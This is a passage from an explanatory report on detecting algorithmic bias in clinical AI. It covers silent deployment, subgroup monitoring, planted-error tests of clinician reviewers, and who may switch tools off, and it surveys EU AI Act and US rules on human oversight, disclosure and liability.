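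Brown and colleagues summed the gaps for race, age and gender into one score, so a smaller age gap could hide a larger racial gap. They also did not test a deliberately biased AI, but recommend doing so in future work.

Such a test matters because an auditor could create a new inequality. If the AI is unreliable for a small group, the auditor might hide nearly all predictions for those patients. Suppose doctors make the right decision for 70% of patients in either group without AI, and good advice raises that to 80% for the larger group. If the auditor hides the advice for the smaller group, its patients are no worse off than they were without AI, but they are now 10 points behind the larger group. Hiding bad advice may be better than showing it, but the smaller group still doesn't have a tool that works.

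Real clinicians might also respond differently. If they learn that the hospital hides doubtful predictions, they may trust the ones they see even more. Brown and colleagues warn that this could do harm if the patient population changes and nobody updates the auditor.

### Measuring errors by group

An auditor judges one prediction at a time, but a hospital also needs to know whether the tool performs worse for one group overall. The easiest time to measure which patients it misses is before anyone uses it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which the AI runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. The hospital then compares the AI's predictions with what happened.

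If an AI predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor prevents it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Silent deployment avoids this problem because nobody sees the predictions, so they cannot change patients' care. The hospital can also calculate miss rates for each group, though it may need to give a follow-up test to a sample of the patients the tool cleared.

The hospital has to keep monitoring a model after launch. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, recommends tracking the model's performance in patient subgroups, how much data is missing, and how often people override the model. Missing data can be an early sign of bias, as with the model that treats a missing blood test as a sign of good health. If poorer patients lack the test more often, a hospital could notice this long before it had seen enough cases of illness to compare how often the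 model misses them in each group.

Little research shows how well such monitoring works. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. It found one guideline, which included little advice on which measures to use. The sources most often reported general measures of accuracy such as the AUC, which can hide a large gap in miss rates between groups.

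El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* that monitoring leads to action more easily when the hospital has already decided who will respond to a problem and how. They found only 18 relevant studies of clinical AI after development, few of which monitored a system in live use. The evidence came mostly from radiology and rich countries.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review, which it does not identify, of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. This suggests that researchers seldom treat continuing oversight as something they should report. It does not establish Yesil's inference that oversight ends when the software goes live, because a hospital may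 monitor a tool without the published study mentioning it.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the tool's errors also needs to know how many they catch. Real errors are a poor guide because nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. The hospital could instead plant errors in cases where it knows the correct answer, as researchers do in experiments. To protect patients, it could use past cases or reveal each planted error before anyone acts on it.

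Suppose a tool misses 20 of 100 ill patients in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, and tests show that reviewers catch 60% of such misses in group A and 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients the tool misses | 20 | 30 |
| Misses the reviewers catch | 12 | 12 |
| Ill patients still missed | 8 | 18 |

The gap between the groups is still 10 patients after the review, because the reviewers caught 12 in each group. A report that listed only those catches would make the review look fair. A hospital can see the remaining gap only if it measures both the tool's miss rate and the reviewers' catch rate.

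Planting errors also allows a much smaller test, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for thousands of patients to find enough who are ill. By the same formula as for miss rates, about 94 planted errors per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 40%. The hospital could spread these errors over many reviewers, but it would need more errors if a few reviewers answered most of the cases.

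A hospital could test its reviewers for bias by adapting counterfactual audits. It would give different reviewers the same case with the same wrong recommendation, changing only the patient's stated identity. The test should also include correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

The trials that planted errors were one-off experiments, so they do not show whether regular testing would make clinicians more careful. Reviewers who know about the tests might concentrate only when they expect one. They may also stop trusting good advice if the hospital plants far more errors than the tool makes. But even if the tests improved nobody's performance, the hospital could use them to check whether its reviewers catch most errors, rather than assuming that they do.

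### Who can switch a tool off

Finding a bias helps patients only if someone can act on it. A doctor can override one recommendation, but usually only the healthcare organisation or the developer can withdraw the tool. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the failure of hospitals and companies to settle who must monitor and correct clinical AI. The American Medical Association has proposed separate responsibilities for doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

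Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose deciding in advance when a system should lose some of its authority. They describe five levels:

- At A0, the AI provides information.
- At A1, it gives advice.
- At A2, it prepares an action, such as an order for a drug, that a clinician must approve.
- At A3, it acts within set limits without approval for each case.
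- At A4, it manages care over time and adapts as it goes.

If the conditions for safe use no longer hold, the hospital withholds an action, moves the system to a lower level or suspends it. For example, a system that orders follow-up scans by itself could drop from A3 to A2, so that a doctor approves each one.

Liu and Liu's proposal is still untested in practice, and moving a system down a level may do little about algorithmic bias. In the hotline experiment, clinicians made every decision themselves and still followed the biased recommendations. If monitoring shows that a tool misses more illness in one group, requiring a doctor's approval could leave most of that bias in place. An extra test for patients in that group whom the tool clears would address the problem more directly.

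Switching the tool off can also be the wrong response. Suppose doctors using the tool miss 20 of 100 ill patients in one group and 30 in another, while doctors without it miss 35 in both. Switching it off would remove the bias but leave both groups worse off. So the hospital needs to know how well its doctors do without the tool, which it could measure during silent deployment. If doctors alone miss only 22 in each group, switching the tool off would mean eight fewer missed patients per 100 in the worse-served group and two more in the other.

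### Whether clinicians should check every output

If hospitals can measure bias better than individual doctors can, the case for making a doctor review every output is weaker. Law professor W. Nicholson Price argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to be the main check on medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and support. In the long term, regulators would evaluate AI systems for use with little clinician oversight, and experts would audit random samples of the systems' decisions.

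The experiments support Price's view of clinicians. People often fail to notice wrong advice, and even a careful doctor sees too few patients to detect a moderate bias. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a reviewer to a good system can therefore worsen the results. A system that needs little oversight could also help clinics with few doctors, as the autonomous eye exams did.

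There is much less evidence for replacing clinicians' review. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. There is a strong case for an outcome trial when a device works without a doctor, though not every device needs one. Many of the studies Lunde found also included little subgroup analysis and often excluded vulnerable patients.

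Random audits would miss some biases too. In a sample of 1,000 decisions, about 100 would involve a group that makes up 10% of patients. If 10% of those patients are ill, the auditors can estimate the tool's miss rate from only about ten people, but they would need 290 to detect the gap in the earlier example. Price's audits would have to include extra patients from small groups, and check people the tool cleared as well as those it flagged.

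In *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that requiring a clinician's review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on that review as a failsafe. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid lump and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor must document the reasons, reassure the patient and risk being blamed for a missed cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

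Human review can be useful even when it is unreliable. The trials with planted errors support the conclusion that it is not a failsafe, and the mock-juror experiments support the worry about blame. But doctors treating simulated sepsis did much better than they would have by always following the AI. In Medicare's Texas pilot, physicians approved 58% of the requests that had not passed the first check, though nobody has published how many of those decisions were right. In Arkansas, taking away the nurses' power to change the result left a patient with too little care. A hospital that removed clinicians' review without a better safeguard in place could miss errors that clinicians now catch.

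Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend a continuing role for doctors in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and they argue that a person must answer for that choice. They write, "A clinician who knows they will answer for the result weighs options differently".

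Holding clinicians accountable may change their decisions without improving them. Clinicians caught no more of GPT-4o's fabrications when the stakes for the patient were higher, and fear of a lawsuit could push a radiologist to accept a probable false alarm. But Parsons and Rodman add that doctors own a decision only if they still reason about it. By that standard, a Cigna doctor who signed after 1.2 seconds did not own the decision.

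The case for letting doctors depart from an AI's recommendation is stronger when the right choice depends on information the software doesn't have. An AI may recommend an operation that is medically correct but that the patient does not want, or recommend discharging someone who cannot climb the stairs at home. But this freedom also allows unequal treatment, as when men and women with similar pain receive different painkillers. Hospitals would therefore have to compare doctors' departures from the AI's advice across patient groups, just as they compare the AI's errors.

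Price's plan and the one from Parsons and Rodman conflict less than they seem. An AI could read a retinal photograph without a doctor checking the result, while the patient and an eye doctor decide together what to do about any disease it finds. Cases are harder when the output almost determines the treatment, such as sending someone home from an emergency department. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests matching oversight to risk, with audits afterwards for administrative tasks and stronger checks beforehand for diagnosis and treatment.

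A trial could test much of this directly. Some clinics would use the AI with no routine review, some would have a clinician review every output, and others would work without AI. Researchers would then compare missed illness, unnecessary treatment and outcomes for each group of patients. If review reduced errors overall but left one group's miss rate unchanged, those patients would need a different safeguard.

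## What the law asks of developers, hospitals and clinicians

Lawmakers in Europe and the US have already decided who must check medical AI, without trials like that to guide them. A law can give those people information about the tool, time to use it and authority to reject the output, or it can do little more than decide whom to blame. By December 2026, governments had postponed or loosened some of the main rules and proposed to scrap another.

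| Rule | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Developers and hospitals | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US ban on discriminatory decision tools | Hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal money | In force, but enforcement is uncertain |
| US exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review | Developers | In force, loosened in January 2026 |
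| US disclosure rule for AI in health records | Makers of record systems | Removal proposed, not final as of August 2026 |
| California law on refusing care | Health insurers | In force since January 2025 |

### Europe's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

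- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The Arkansas nurses had no power to override the system and restore a patient's hours of care. A European system whose overseers lacked that power would seem to break this rule, although the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

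The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities.

Neither article refers to how much time an overseer should have. "Support" could include time, but the Act lets hospitals organise their own resources. A doctor who has one minute to review each risk score might therefore still count as an overseer.

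Hospitals must also keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum may be too short to detect a bias. Detecting the 10-point gap in the earlier example takes 2,900 patients per group, but five doctors who each see 20 patients a week from the smaller group see only 2,600 in six months. A missed cancer may also be discovered a year later, when the hospital may no longer have the log of what the tool advised.

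Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in general, but does not require overseers to compare results between groups of patients. The Act makes developers mainly responsible for dealing with bias. They must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination.

### A duty to be aware of automation bias

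Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. The developer must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, but the Act does not require anyone to show that awareness helps overseers catch more errors. The experiments give reason to doubt that it does, since physicians trained in AI still followed planted errors and general warnings had mixed results.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, for example, but cannot reduce the number of scans a radiologist has to read. The paper also discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. An inspector can check that the instructions include a warning, but could hardly prove that a doctor was unaware of the risk at a particular time.

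A more enforceable rule would set a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch in every group of patients. The Act has a similarly concrete requirement for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this rule doesn't apply to diagnoses.

### Which medical systems are covered, and from when

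A medical system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. The second is if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triaging emergency patients or helping public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, give an appointment-scheduling tool as an example of medical software for which the Act sets no specific duties.

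The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European hospital that uses an AI image reader in December 2026 therefore has no duty under the Act to appoint a competent overseer, though medical device law already applies to the product.

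According to the Omnibus, the delay was due to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. Hospitals also appear to have been unprepared. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for their obligations.

The amendments also weakened the existing duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Developers and hospitals now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The European Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law gives equivalent protection. Whether this weakens oversight will depend on which requirements it limits.

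Another amendment should make bias easier to find. Hospitals may now process sensitive personal data, including ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Previously, the Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to do this. A hospital needs to know patients' ethnicity to compare a tool's miss rates between ethnic groups.

### The US ban on discriminatory tools

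The most direct US rule on algorithmic bias comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a section that bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024), so a tool that performs equally badly for everyone does not break the rule.

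The HHS rule also covers tools that don't use AI. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that it applies even to a paper flowchart for triage. It would also apply to the old kidney equation that included a race term.

Since May 2025, hospitals and doctors have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that could discriminate and to reduce the risk. This duty applies to tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic. A model that receives only a chest X-ray might therefore not be covered, even if it misses more illness in Black patients. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but hospitals and doctors would not have had to check the model for bias.

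When HHS issued the rule, it said that what counts as reasonable could depend on an organisation's size and on what the developer had told it about possible discrimination. A large hospital network has enough patients to compare miss rates quickly, but a doctor working alone does not, and the rule does not provide any data. The rule comes close to blaming small practices without giving them the means to avoid that blame. The American Medical Association opposed this part of the rule when HHS proposed it in 2022, calling it a "sweeping liability proposal".

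It is also unclear how firmly HHS will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology pointed to changing policy priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of several online compliance guides.

A federal court has since struck down parts of the 2024 regulations. HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remain in effect. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the affected provisions are void only to the extent that they define sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling therefore leaves in place the ban on tools that discriminate by race, age or disability. But if an LLM recommended needless mental health assessments for patients because they were transgender, HHS would not enforce the affected provisions against the hospital that used it.

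### When a clinician's review replaces the FDA's

US law also treats a clinician's ability to check software as a reason not to regulate it. Since 2016, some decision support software has not counted as a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. To be exempt, the software must give recommendations to a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

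A program that recommends a blood pressure drug could qualify for the exemption if it shows the patient's readings, the guideline it followed and any missing information. An AI that reads X-rays would not qualify, however well it explained its answers.

The exemption encourages developers to give clinicians information. But the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for urgent decisions as a device, partly because clinicians would be unlikely to have time for an independent review.

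In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance, which had treated software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The sepsis experiment only partly supports this change. A single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options to avoid, but it also made doctors more likely to copy the AI's plan.

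The bigger weakness is that the law requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but not that those who do so catch the errors. In the skin cancer experiment, LLM explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice. A clear explanation of one patient's result also doesn't show a doctor how often the software is wrong for each group. Software can therefore avoid FDA review because of a safeguard that is poorly suited to finding algorithmic bias.

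Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk. If neither hospitals nor developers and vendors monitor these systems, a model that was fair where it was developed could become biased at a new hospital without anyone noticing.

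### Disclosing how a model was tested

Hospitals can check a tool for bias more easily if they know how its developer built and tested it. A rule that HHS finalised in December 2023 requires makers of certified health-record software to provide a "model card" for the AI that comes with it. The card includes details such as the data behind the model and how the developer assessed its fairness. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The rule does not cover AI tools that a hospital buys separately.

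HHS has proposed to end the model-card requirement. The proposal would remove 34 of the 60 requirements for certified record systems and revise seven others, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a page from ASTP/ONC, the HHS office responsible. The office still listed it as a proposal in August 2026. The model-card requirement would end as soon as HHS published the final rule, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

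Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives two reasons for the change. HHS says nobody has shown that the cards are clinically useful, and it wants to follow the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason is somewhat persuasive, since a doctor with one minute per patient is unlikely to read a technical document, but a hospital committee choosing between two products has more time. If one card showed that a model missed 30% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill white patients, the committee could reject it before any doctor had to catch its errors.

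Abolishing the cards would also make the anti-discrimination rule harder to follow. Hospitals would still have to make reasonable efforts to find discriminatory tools, but developers would no longer have to give them some of the information they need.

### Laws that require a physician to refuse care

Several US states have made rules for insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. California's Senate Bill 1120 reserves that decision for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. AI may help, but it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data, and it must not discriminate. State regulators can inspect the tools.

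Texas has barred automated systems from making these refusals, wholly or partly, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

These laws give reviewers authority, and California's also specifies some of the information that the software must consider. None of them sets a minimum time for each case. Cigna already had a doctor sign every refusal, but the doctors did so within seconds. Arizona's requirement for individual review is better suited to preventing this than a rule requiring a physician to make the decision, but a regulator would still need records of how long reviewers spent and how often they disagreed with the software.

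State insurance laws also have limited reach. They generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, such as those in the UnitedHealth case, or to employers that pay for their workers' care directly. Because they mostly protect people whose insurers refuse to pay, they do not help a patient whom a hospital's risk score wrongly ranks as healthy.

In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that go further, stating that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously, in both treatment and insurance. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind coverage refusals, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. That would give doctors and patients something specific to challenge. But a strict ban on autonomous decisions could rule out the autonomous eye exams that narrowed the gap between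 Black and Asian patients at Johns Hopkins.

### Who answers for the harm

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. Its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, says that the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should be accountable for any harm. The policy acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says they must still justify the decision they make with it. The policy is a recommendation to the state boards, not a law, and does not by itself give doctors more information, time or authority.

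In November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

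Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use a tool that misses 30% of cancers in one group and 20% in another. A doctor accepts the tool's all-clear for a patient in the first group who turns out to have cancer. Under the Federation's policy, the doctor would be responsible for the mistake, even if nobody had disclosed the miss rates. Under the AMA's policy, the hospital and perhaps the vendor would be responsible. The AMA's approach places more responsibility on organisations that can measure the tool's errors across many patients.

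The AMA has an interest in protecting its members, and a doctor who cannot be sued has one less reason to check the AI's advice. Losing that reason may do little harm, though, if accountability changes doctors' decisions without improving them.

At present, a contract can leave doctors with the responsibility. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the software developer was not held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Contracts can also require a hospital to cover a vendor's legal costs. If a patient won $1 million from the vendor, the hospital might have to reimburse the vendor, which would then have less reason to fix the tool. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October 2026 framework targets such clauses.

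Even if vendors were liable, individual lawsuits would be a poor way to deal with a moderate bias. The tool in the example misses 30 of every 100 patients with cancer in the worse-served group. It would have missed 20 at the other group's miss rate, so the bias accounts for 10 of the 30 missed cancers. With no other evidence, the chance that the bias caused any one patient's missed diagnosis is one in three. Civil courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not to have caused the harm, so each of the 30 patients could fail to prove that the bias was responsible.
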